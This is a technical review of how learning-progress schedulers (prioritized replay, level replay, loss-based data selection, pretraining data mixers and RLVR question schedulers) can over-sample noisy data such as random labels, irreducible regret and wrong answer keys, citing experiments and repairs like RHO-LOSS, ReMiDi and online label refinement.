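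The third test used 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. UPER had a higher median score than the other methods throughout training. One comparison agent had the same ensemble and differed only in using the temporal-difference error as its priority, so the choice of priority explains UPER's gain over that agent. But Carrasco-Davis and colleagues measured over-sampling only in the slot machine and the maze, and Burda and colleagues had seen no noisy-TV behaviour in ordinary Atari games, so the Atari gain may have had causes other than noise.

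### Levels with large value errors

Some environments generate a new layout, or level, for each episode, and a scheduler can choose which levels the agent plays again. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each level by the average size of the agent's value errors the last time it played that level. They reasoned that an agent that always fails a level learns to predict failure, so its errors there are small, while on a level at the edge of its ability, the results keep changing and the errors stay large until it learns to solve the level consistently.

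The sampler ranks the levels by score and draws each with a probability that depends only on its rank. In the simplest version, the probability is proportional to 1/rank. With 200 levels, the top ten then receive half of these draws, even if their scores are barely higher than the rest. A fixed share of all replays goes to levels the agent has not played recently, which keeps the scores up to date. The method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games from a standard benchmark.

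Jiang and colleagues write that a suitable score should fall as the agent revisits a level, because otherwise the sampler could keep choosing the same few levels. Value error does not fall if chance decides the outcome. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and the agent correctly predicts its success rate p at the start of each episode. Its average absolute error is then 2p(1−p), the same score that ALP-GMM gives such a task. This score is highest when p = 1/2, as in a coin flip, and does not fall however often the agent repeats the task.

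### Levels that look alike

Later schedulers prioritize levels with high regret, the difference between the return that the best policy for a level would earn and the return that the agent earns. An impossible level has zero regret because even the best policy fails. However, regret can remain high on a level where the agent has nothing left to learn, because the best policy for that level may rely on information that the agent doesn't have.

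*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates irreducible regret with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong side gives −1. The best policy for either maze gets 1, but an agent that can't tell them apart averages 0 whatever it does, so its regret of 1 is irreducible. If the pool also contains ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, their regret can never exceed 0.9. A scheduler that always picks the maze with the highest regret will end up alternating between the two T-mazes, even if the agent hasn't learned to solve any of the ordinary mazes.

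This example is deterministic, and the outcome is unpredictable only because the agent lacks information, as with the car coming round the corner. The same is true of an exam question whose correct answer depends on a diagram missing from the page. True learning progress on the T-mazes would be zero, so a scheduler that could measure it exactly would stop sampling them.

The experiments gave the scheduler exact regret, so estimation error did not affect the results. Level replay scored by regret trained the agent almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary mazes. In a second version, the scheduler could blindfold the agent and did so on almost every level it replayed. The agent still learned to solve many of the test mazes, but fewer than with the repaired method.

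The harm was clearest in a game with 64 levers, one of which was correct. On some levels the agent could see which one, and on others it had to guess, with stakes ten times as high. The scheduler chose the guessing levels almost every time. The agent learned to guess, which succeeds once in 64 attempts, and then failed on the levels where it could see the answer. On four simulated robots, where some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot could not know, regret-based replay averaged −50, −19, 67 and 126 on ordinary walking. The repaired method reached 257, 321, 193 and 344.

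The repair, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the highest-regret levels for a fixed time. It then starts a new set of levels and rejects any that the agent could not tell apart from the earlier ones. ReMiDi doesn't need to test whether regret is reducible, because training moves on in either case. However, it requires a way to identify which levels look alike to the agent. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their small environments, but they acknowledge that it may be impractical elsewhere.

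These experiments measured both the choice of levels and the resulting harm, and they are some of the cleanest demonstrations of a noisy-TV failure in a curriculum. They are also artificial, because Beukman and colleagues designed the environments to contain irreducible regret. They note that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing schedulers estimate regret badly.

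### What regret estimates track

Schedulers estimate regret because the best possible return in a complex environment is unknown. A common estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus its current prediction. If a coin decides the outcome, one lucky win sets the highest return to 1, as if the agent could always win, and the estimate stays at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another common estimate, positive value loss, averages only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted.

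In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the robot's success rate p. The estimate based on the best past return did not correlate with the learnability score p(1−p) and correlated slightly with the success rate itself. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often received high scores. The robot therefore spent a large part of its practice on levels from which it had little left to learn.

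Positive value loss would have done much better with accurate predictions. If an agent correctly predicts its success rate p, its return exceeds the prediction by 1 − p in a fraction p of episodes, so the average positive error at the start of an episode is exactly p(1−p). The weak correlation therefore supports Rutherford and colleagues' suggestion that the robot predicts its own returns badly because it sees only a small part of its surroundings. The scheduler was following errors in the value estimates, which wastes practice as a noisy television does, although the levels it over-samples are easy rather than random.

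Their replacement, Sampling For Learnability, tests the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1−p), and draws about half of each training batch from them. To evaluate it, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the ones it handled worst. The new method beat the existing schedulers on these levels in the single-robot task and two grid-world benchmarks, and it also beat them in a version with several robots. In the single-robot task, a scheduler with near-exact regret did about as well, but only when they removed unsolvable levels from its pool.

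All of these environments were deterministic, so a middling success rate reflected the agent's inconsistency. The study measured what the samplers chose and how much those choices mattered, but did not test the samplers with noise. The replacement is likely to do worse there, since p(1−p), where p is the success rate, is highest for a coin flip. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest scoring a level by how much the reward varies when the agent plays it repeatedly. In a random environment, this score would measure the noise directly.

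An estimate can also be too low. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse could learn to look for the cheese instead of the corner only from the rare mazes with cheese elsewhere. When these mazes made up 1 percent of the pool, regret-based schedulers over-sampled them, and the mouse learned the right goal. With random sampling, they had to make up about 10 percent of the pool.

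In a harder game with keys and chests, one of these schedulers did worse than random sampling. It estimated regret from the best return achieved so far, but the mouse rarely earned a high return by chance on the informative levels, so the scheduler underestimated regret on those levels. With exact best returns, it worked well. This over-sampling was useful, so a high share of unusual data doesn't by itself show that a scheduler has failed.

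### Training examples with random labels

In supervised training, the equivalent of prioritised replay is to train mostly on high-loss examples. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested two such methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the examples by giving them random labels, shuffling their pixels or replacing the image with random pixels.

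One method, Selective Backprop, compares each example's loss with recent losses and trains on the example with probability

(share of recent losses that are lower)^β

It trains on half of the examples it sees when β = 1, and on a third when β = 2. The other method draws examples in proportion to their loss, but only when it estimates that this will reduce the gradient's variance. The table shows each method's lowest test error, in percent, averaged over five runs.

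| Training method | Clean data | 25% random labels | 50% random labels | 50% random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Selective Backprop, trains on half | 4.3 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| Selective Backprop, trains on a third | 4.4 | 12.3 | 33.7 | 17.9 |
| Variance-based, at most a third | 4.8 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 6.9 |

On clean data, Selective Backprop matched standard training while updating the network on a half or a third as many examples. When half the labels were random, the more selective version (β = 2) had two and a half times the error of standard training. Greater selectivity can raise the share of corrupted examples used for training. If the corrupted half always had the highest losses, it would make up 75 percent of the selected examples with β = 1 and 87.5 percent with β = 2.

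Hu and colleagues also counted the corrupted examples in each batch when a quarter of the data was corrupted. Both methods selected more of them than standard training did, for all three kinds of corruption. The variance-based method probably avoided serious harm because it switched itself off for most of training. It also gave almost no speedup on the corrupted data.

They then tried ranking examples by the entropy of the network's prediction, which doesn't depend on the recorded label. With half the labels random, this version reached an error within 20 percent of standard training's best after half as many updates. With random images, it did worse than ranking by loss. A clear photograph of a frog labelled "truck" has a high loss, but the network's prediction may have low entropy, which would rank the example low. An image of random pixels is more likely to produce a high-entropy prediction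 and so be ranked high.

### Selection with a reference model

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS, which scores each example by its reducible loss, the current model's loss minus a reference model's. At each step they drew a large random batch and trained on the top-scoring tenth. They ran each method, including uniform sampling, on clean data and again with 10 percent of the labels changed at random. This comparison is needed to attribute harm to over-sampling. The table gives final test accuracy in percent for three image collections.

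| Selection method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy | CINIC-10, clean | CINIC-10, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 87 | 85 | 54 | 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Highest loss | 90 | 28 | 42 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| Largest gradient norm | 61 | 23 | 42 | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Gradient norm, reweighted | 89 | 84 | 55 | 48 | 82 | 79 |
| RHO-LOSS | 91 | 91 | 61 | 60 | 83 | 82 |

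On CIFAR-10, the bad labels lowered accuracy by 2 points with uniform sampling and by 62 points with selection by loss. The setup was close to the worst case, because one label in ten was wrong and the sampler kept one example in ten, so mislabeled images could make up nearly all of the selected examples. Mindermann and colleagues confirmed that selection by loss or gradient norm picked far more corrupted examples than uniform sampling. On CINIC-10, selection by loss was 44 points behind uniform sampling even on clean data, so noise explains only part of its poor result there.

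The reweighted gradient method chooses examples with large gradients more often but counts each of them less, as the weights in prioritised replay do. It lost only 5 points to noise on CIFAR-10, while the plain gradient method lost 38. The reweighted method also draws examples at random, while the plain method takes the top tenth, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Still, the results suggest that over-sampling does much less damage if the trainer corrects for it.

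The bad labels lowered RHO-LOSS's accuracy by at most one point. The method worked even with a reference model that had 21 times fewer parameters than the main one and was 11.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. It also doesn't need extra data, because a developer can split the training set in two and train a reference model on each half to score the other half.

Random label errors are the easy case for a reference model. Mindermann and colleagues also tested the method on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web whose labels contain natural errors. They trained the reference model on a tenth of the same pictures, and it was only 62 percent accurate. RHO-LOSS still reached uniform sampling's best accuracy in 2 passes through the data and ended at 72 percent, compared with 70 percent for uniform sampling and 65 percent for selection by loss. The errors that the reference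 model shared with the training data evidently did not outweigh the method's benefit. Nobody had marked which labels were wrong, so the experiment measured accuracy but not over-sampling of mislabelled pictures.

Accuracy also fell a lot with selection by loss and by gradient norm when Mindermann and colleagues added ambiguous images or made the wrong labels follow the mistakes classifiers typically make. Both conditions are closer to human disagreement than uniformly random labels are.

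### Mixing sources for pretraining

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a scheduler that adjusts how much data is drawn from each source during pretraining. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) treats the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit problem, with the training loss on the chosen source as the reward. The loss is already available, so the method adds almost no computation, and it reached lower loss on held-out text in fewer steps than the methods it was compared with. *Aioli* (2024), which puts several mixing methods into one framework, notes that this rule can be loosely read as giving larger shares to groups with high loss.

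High loss is a poor guide here because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, even for an ideal model. An extreme case is a source of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), drawn evenly from a vocabulary of about 50,000. No model can achieve an average loss below the natural log of 50,000, about 10.8, on this source. If nine other sources had a loss of 3 each, a mixer that assigned shares in proportion to loss would give the random source 29 percent of the training data, compared with 10 percent under equal shares.

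*Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) makes this criticism of online data mixing and offers a repair. During training, it fits a curve to the loss on each source:

predicted loss after n samples = ε + b × n^−a

Here ε is the floor below which the loss cannot fall, and a and b describe how quickly it approaches the floor. The slope of the curve gives the expected fall in loss per additional sample:

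learning speed = a × (predicted loss − ε) / n

Suppose web text has a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 2.5, and computer code has a loss of 1.6 and a floor of 0.8. A mixer that follows loss samples more web text. If a and n are the same for both, the learning speed is higher for code, because its reducible loss is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for web text. The learning speed for random tokens is about zero.

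Using an estimate of each source's error floor makes the scheduler follow learning progress again, and it is practical because there are few sources and each supplies a lot of data. The weak point is the estimate itself, because early in training a source with a high floor and one that the model is learning slowly can produce similar error curves.

No published experiment seems to have put a source of known noise in the pool of a mixer of this kind, so nobody seems to have measured over-sampling and harm together in pretraining. Several studies have measured harm at a fixed level of noise. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on web text with 1, 5 or 20 percent random tokens. Compared with training without noise, the loss on clean text was only 0.2 percent higher with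 5 percent noise and about 1 percent higher with 20 percent. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks barely changed, from 71.2 percent without noise to 71.3 percent with 20 percent noise.

These figures give a rough estimate of the harm from over-sampling noise. If a mixer raised the share of random text from 5 to 20 percent, the loss on clean text would rise by a little under 1 percent, including the effect of the clean text that the noise displaced. This is far milder than the collapse in the image experiments. One likely reason is that a language model can detect gibberish from the preceding tokens and predict it separately, whereas a mislabeled photograph looks like any other. Larger models may also fail suddenly during training, with the loss shooting up. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) investigates this by adding random tokens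 to part of the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4, and finds that the choice of noise tokens makes little difference.

Random tokens are also only a stand-in for the bad text on the web, so *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) adds tests with shuffled passages and with real web pages that another model had sorted into clean and noisy. However, it too fixes the amount of noise in advance.

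Ru and colleagues also tried patterned noise, in which the random tokens, 5 percent of the data, clustered in a narrow part of the vocabulary. The model learned this noise more easily than evenly spread noise, and its loss on clean text was lower. But a linear classifier using the model's internal features was less accurate, at 69.8 percent compared with 71.1 percent for evenly spread noise. The difference disappeared with a more flexible classifier, so the evidence that patterned noise does more harm to the features is weak. A mixer that follows learning speed would give patterned noise more weight than evenly spread noise, because the model's loss on the patterned noise falls.

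## Reinforcement learning of language models with wrong answer keys

When a language model learns mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning, a program usually marks its answers against a stored key. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A wrong key contains the same mistake every time the model sees the problem, like the fixed wrong labels in the image experiments. But an image classifier learns from a wrong label every time it sees one, while a language model is pushed towards a wrong key only if one of its rollouts matches it. This affects how much harm wrong keys do and which of them a scheduler selects.

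### How schedulers choose questions

The simplest rule for selecting questions drops every question whose rollouts all pass or all fail, because GRPO gets no gradient from such a group. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes DAPO, an open-source training system published in 2025, as building its batches this way. Such systems generate answers to more questions than a batch needs, then discard the uninformative groups. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes that some newer schedulers avoid the extra rollouts by estimating pass rates from earlier results, though those results can be out of date by the time the scheduler returns to a question.

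Other developers filter questions before training starts. The pipeline in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) keeps questions that a weak model rarely solves, then removes those that the model to be trained never solves or solves too often. *DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 used a fixed curriculum, which switched from easy to hard questions after a set number of steps. A fixed curriculum doesn't respond to the model's results, so noise in those results can't change which questions it selects.

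Many schedulers favour questions with a pass rate p near one half, where the learnability score p(1−p) is highest. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) rank questions by this score and report higher final accuracy, reached in as little as a third of the training steps. Gao and colleagues train a second model to predict the pass rate. This method finds medium-difficulty questions 12 to 17 times faster than generating rollouts for every candidate.

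A third group of schedulers uses the size of the advantage, the number by which GRPO weights each rollout. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, sort questions into categories, such as five levels of difficulty, and treat the average absolute advantage in a category as the model's learning gain there. With right-or-wrong marks and a pass rate of p, a passing rollout has an advantage of (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) and a failing one has −p/√(p(1−p)), so

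average absolute advantage = 2√(p(1−p))

This value is 1 at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.6 at 10 or 90 percent, and 0 at 0 or 100 percent. The scheduler keeps a moving average of it for each category and samples each category with probability proportional to e^(average/τ). A lower τ concentrates sampling on the categories with the highest averages.

DUMP applies the same idea to whole data sources. For each source it averages the latest 300 absolute advantages and adds a bonus for sources it has rarely tried:

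score = average absolute advantage + √(2 log(total samples + 1) / (samples from this source + 1))

After 10,000 total samples, a source sampled 50 times gets a bonus of 0.60, and one sampled 500 times gets 0.19. The bonus ensures that the scheduler detects when a neglected source becomes learnable.

Chen and colleagues justify their signal by noting that the gradient from each rollout is proportional to its advantage, so the signal has the same weakness as the gradient norm. If a faulty checker randomly passes half of all answers in a category, that category gets the maximum score of 1 throughout training. With τ = 0.2, the scheduler would draw it about seven times as often as a category that the model passes 90 percent of the time. Random marks therefore produce a large advantage, whereas Wang and colleagues write that noisy tasks may show a small one. Their description is true of tasks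 the model always fails.

Neither study included wrong answer keys, and the gains on clean data were uneven. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Chen and colleagues' curriculum scored 17.5 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 13.8 percent under random sampling. The difference is about one of the competition's 30 questions. On a broader set of 500 problems, the model scored slightly lower with the curriculum, 76.1 percent compared with 77.4 percent.

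*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of regret instead. A question scores zero if every rollout fails, and otherwise scores one minus the fraction of rollouts that pass. If each of n rollouts passes with probability p, the expected score is 1 − (1−p)^n − p. With eight rollouts, this is highest when p is about 26 percent. A program generates the puzzles and checks the answers by rule, so wrong keys should be rare, but a bug could affect every puzzle of a given type.

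### Wrong keys that the model can match

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong answer keys into two kinds. A wrong key is inactive if the model never produces the answer it lists. Every rollout on that question then fails, which wastes computation but doesn't teach the model anything false. A wrong key is active if the model sometimes produces the listed answer. Training then rewards that answer and makes it more likely.

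The formal definition sets the threshold at a probability of exactly zero. Language models give almost every answer some small probability, so in practice the difference is one of degree. If the model gives a particular wrong answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains it less than 1 percent of the time.

When a question has a wrong key, the recorded pass rate is how often the model gives that wrong answer. A filter that drops uniform groups usefully discards inactive wrong keys, but it keeps most active ones. If the model matches a wrong key 20 percent of the time, a filter using eight rollouts keeps that key on 83 percent of visits. A scheduler that favours pass rates near one half would give its highest priority to a wrong key that matches half of the model's answers. This is an inference from the selection rules, as none of the studies of wrong keys described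 here counted how many wrong keys a filter selected.

The same reasoning suggests that over-sampling of questions with wrong keys would grow during training. Suppose 10 percent of the questions in a pool have wrong keys. Half of these keys are inactive, and 30 percent of rollouts match the other half. The model passes half of the correctly keyed questions about 50 percent of the time, and always passes or always fails the rest. Questions with wrong keys then make up about 10 percent of what the filter keeps, the same as their share of the pool. Once the model's pass rate on the learnable questions rises from 50 to 95 percent, the filter drops most of them. If the model still matches the wrong keys at the same rate, the share of kept questions with wrong keys rises to 24 percent.

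However, that rate is unlikely to stay constant. Rewards for the wrong answer push it up, while practice on similar questions with correct keys pushes it down. If the model settles on the correct answer, the wrong key becomes inactive and the filter drops the question. If the model settles on the wrong answer, all rollouts eventually pass and the filter also drops the question, but only after the model has learned the mistake. An active wrong key therefore traps the curriculum for less time than a random checker does, though it may do more harm.

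Zhu and Kang (2026) provide some indirect support for this inference in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions whose keys were wrong answers the model had given earlier. Its average training reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because it was already inclined to make those mistakes. An increase of that size would, for example, raise a pass rate of 20 percent to about 50 percent, the rate that many schedulers are designed to select.

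They also tested DAPO and another method that drops uniform groups, using data in which 50 percent of the keys were wrong. Neither did consistently better than plain GRPO, so the filter did not protect the model. The reported comparison doesn't show whether the filter made things worse, because both methods also change other parts of training, and the comparison on clean data used only plain GRPO.

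Filtering for difficult questions could also raise the share of wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks that keep only the pictures existing models get wrong. In one collection, 67 percent of the 726 pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled. Filtering a question pool with a weak model may have the same effect, although removing questions that the main model never solves would remove the inactive wrong keys.

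### How much the wrong keys cost

To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 800 mathematics questions with 10 to 90 percent of the answer keys corrupted. For inactive noise, they replaced keys with text the model was unlikely to produce. For active noise, they replaced keys during training with wrong answers the model itself had generated, which makes active noise a severe test. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks, with and without their repair method, online label refinement. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 percent.

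| Share of wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with repair | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active wrong keys did more harm than inactive ones at every noise level, but with plain GRPO the gap was less than 2 points at 30 to 70 percent noise. The gap was wider on three tests outside mathematics, where the model averaged 57.2 percent after training with half the keys wrong and inactive, and 49.1 percent with half wrong and active. With 90 percent active noise, the model ended up worse than before training. The results with the repair don't fall steadily as noise increases, which suggests that chance differences between runs may account for a few points.

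With inactive keys, performance also fell 8 points between the 10 and 50 percent levels, although these keys contribute no gradient. Inactive keys take up places in the batch, so the model learns from fewer questions at each step. A filter that replaces uniform groups with useful ones should recover some of this loss, so it could help with inactive noise but hurt with active noise.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found models more tolerant of wrong answer keys. They trained models from the Qwen and Llama families, mostly on 2,048 questions each, and replaced some keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Up to 30 percent wrong keys made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70 percent wrong keys, while Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph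 puzzles did worse at 50 percent and above.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen's pretraining included far more mathematics. Llama reached high rewards quickly, but its written reasoning often did not support its answers, which suggests it was memorising them. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically regardless of the share of wrong keys. A scheduler that measured learning progress from those rewards would have recorded almost the same progress on wrong keys as on correct ones.

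Before corrupting any answer keys, the study removed questions that the model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, so this filter could not select for wrong keys. The results show how much harm a fixed share of wrong keys does. A scheduler that raises that share during training could take it from a harmless level to a harmful one.

Zhu and Kang dispute that there is a harmless range. They examined a data set that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from entirely wrong keys, and found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked a correct answer wrong because its format differed. After they removed these questions, training on wrong keys gave 8 to 10 percent lower accuracy than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding the model just for putting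 its answer in the required format.

Zhu and Kang measured losses from 1.5 percent when 10 percent of the keys were wrong to 9.8 percent when all of them were. This conflicts less with the results of Rahman and colleagues than it first appears, since a loss of 1 or 2 percent could look like little difference on a graph. Zhu and Kang also found that errors in real data had a similar effect. They checked 600 database questions from a widely used training set and corrected 372. Five models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

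Some of the stronger claims of noise tolerance come from experiments that flipped marks at random. If 40 percent of marks are flipped independently, a correct answer still passes 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 40 percent, so the average update points in the right direction. With a wrong key, the correct answer always fails, so the errors don't average out over repeated visits.

Keys drawn at random from the integers up to 1,000 did the most damage in Zhu and Kang's tests, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 percent less accurate than before training. Most of these keys would be inactive and should do no harm, so the damage may come from rare matches. In a group of 16, a single passing rollout has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, so a chance match produces a large update towards a wrong answer. If every key in a pool were random, a filter for mixed groups would fill its batches with these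 matches.

### Repairing keys during training

Yang and colleagues' repair relies on a pattern they saw early in training. With half the answer keys wrong, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate both on questions with correct keys and on those with wrong keys. Practice on the questions with correct keys improved general skills, which carried over to the others. Accuracy on the questions with wrong keys began to lag only later.

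They also derive a limit on how much noise this process can withstand. Let G_c and G_n be the average sizes of the advantages on questions with correct and wrong keys, and let γ measure how strongly learning on one question carries over to another. Correct answers keep gaining on wrong ones if

share of wrong keys < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

With γ = 0.5 and equal advantages, the limit on the share of wrong keys is one third. The proof assumes that the model initially prefers the correct answer to the wrong key and that learning carries over between questions. The limit applies to the questions used for training, so a scheduler could exceed it by raising the share of wrong keys from 25 percent of the pool to 40 percent of the selected questions.

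Online label refinement works as follows:

- For the first few passes through the data, the model trains on the recorded keys while the system stores its most common answer to each question and the share of rollouts giving that answer.
- The system then fits a straight line to those shares over time.
- If the slope is above a threshold and the current majority answer is also the most frequent one in the question's history, that answer replaces the key. Otherwise the recorded key stays in use.

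The best threshold tested was a rise of 0.05 per pass, after five initial passes. If the majority answer appeared in 3, 4, 5, 5 and then 6 of eight rollouts, its share rose by about 0.09 per pass, which is above the threshold. The replacement is a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct because the model's own rollouts agree on it. The repair therefore uses learning progress to correct data instead of selecting it.

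At 50 percent active noise, more than 90 percent of the selected majority answers were correct. Dropping either condition lowered this accuracy by about 20 percent. With 4,000 questions and half the keys wrong, the repair also raised average accuracy, from 37.8 to 41.4 percent under active noise and from 40.5 to 46.1 percent under inactive noise.

Keeping only the examples with the smallest loss, a common remedy in image classification, reduced accuracy to 18.1 percent under 50 percent active noise, well below that of the untrained model. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all rollouts received the same reward, so the method selects questions from which the model learns nothing.

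A rising majority does not guarantee a correct answer. If the current key is wrong and the model is steadily learning it, that answer's share also rises and stays consistent, so the system keeps it. The system could also replace a correct key with a common mistake. *DE-Venus* (2026) uses a stricter version that compares the new answer's history with that of the current key, and replaces the key only if the new answer is reliable enough and ahead by a set margin. This should prevent some bad replacements, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes more and more often.

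### Difficulty measured from a few rollouts

All of these schedulers depend on pass rates, which they usually estimate from 8 or 16 rollouts. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such estimates are in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They started from a claim by Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao that some hard questions are "unlearnable", meaning the model occasionally solves them but hardly improves on them with training.

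Chakma and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five times on 1,023 mathematics questions. Its average reward per 100 training steps rose by 0.042 on the supposedly unlearnable questions, 0.112 on hard questions classed as learnable, and 0.380 on easy ones. The model was therefore still learning the first group, at roughly a third of the rate for the second. A scheduler that permanently dropped the first group would lose that progress.

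The list of unlearnable questions was much less stable than the effect. From the same 292 hard candidates, each training run on its own gave a list of 145 to 150 questions. The published rule removes a candidate if any run recorded no reward for it, which left 74 questions after five runs. Removing a candidate only if all five runs recorded no reward left 228. Of the 218 questions the published rule removed, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts each.

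They then calculated how well two independent measurements of the same model would agree on which questions it passes at most 10 percent of the time. Agreement here is the number of such questions found in both measurements divided by the number found in at least one.

| Rollouts per question | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| about 242 | 0.90 |

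With eight rollouts and two lists of the same length, about 23 percent of the questions on each list are missing from the other. Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before taking the measurements, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. The figure for 242 rollouts is an extrapolation beyond the 128 they used. All these numbers depend on the model and the questions, because most disagreements involve questions close to the threshold.

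When a scheduler rescores questions from a few rollouts, many apparent changes in difficulty are due to chance. If it selects questions with three to five passes out of eight, it will select a question 71 percent of the time if the true pass rate is 50 percent, and 20 percent of the time if the true pass rate is 20 percent. These errors mostly bring the selection closer to uniform sampling and don't favour questions with wrong keys in particular.

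The problem is worse for a scheduler that follows changes in the pass rate of single questions. In Chakma and colleagues' training runs, each question came up about once every 18 steps, and the reward on a learnable question rose by about 0.02 in that time. But even if the true pass rate stays at 10 percent, the measured pass rates of two groups of eight rollouts differ by 0.11 on average, so the scheduler would respond almost entirely to chance.

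Using older results gives more data, but the model changes in the meantime. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), 59 percent of the questions that started with a pass rate between 37.5 and 62.5 percent were still in that range after 100 training steps, and 30 percent after 500. Some of this movement is probably measurement error. The ranking of questions changed much less, with a correlation of 0.85 between the initial and current pass rates after 500 steps. Old results are therefore more useful for ranking questions than for deciding whether a question is of medium difficulty.

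*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead pools results from questions with similar content and reasoning. The method needs no extra rollouts and improved accuracy for the same rollout budget. However, a question with a wrong key would take on part of the score of similar questions, so pooling could hide the difference that might reveal the error.

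Unreliable labels need not do much damage to the trained model. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters that removed 5.0 and 27.6 percent of the usable training signal, and the resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size, but it suggests that a fairly arbitrary choice of questions does little harm when the answer keys are correct.

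### Learnability apart from the pass rate

Questions with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how much the model improves on them. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics questions for 20 passes and recorded the reward on each question throughout. They classed about 41 percent of the questions as learnable. Training on only those questions took 3.6 times fewer steps to reach the same accuracy as training on the whole pool. The classification was largely consistent across separate runs on different samples of questions.

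They then grouped questions by initial pass rate and split each group into halves with larger and smaller gains. The two halves started with almost identical average pass rates, but training on the half with larger gains produced a better model in every comparison. The difference was largest for mathematics questions that the model initially almost never solved, where the best accuracy was 43.4 percent with the larger-gain half and 33.8 percent with the other. A scheduler that used only the current pass rate would have treated the two halves alike.

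Measuring gains over a full training run would cost as much as the run itself, so Zhou and colleagues estimate them with a short one. They train a copy of the model on 512 questions, about 3 percent of the main mathematics pool, and test both the original and the copy on every question. Each question then gets

score = (1 − pass rate before) × max(0, pass rate after − pass rate before)

The sampling weight is this score raised to the power 0.3, with a minimum of 0.05. In mathematics, this weighting increased the model's best accuracy from 39.7 percent under uniform sampling to 41.1 percent. It also improved two existing schedulers that estimate difficulty during training.

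The main experiments did not include wrong keys, but the design should offer some protection against them. The copy never trains on 97 percent of the questions it is scored on, so it can't have memorised their keys. If the copy gets better at mathematics, it will usually match a wrong key less often, and the score will be zero. This protection fails if the keys have a consistent error that the copy can learn from its 512 questions.

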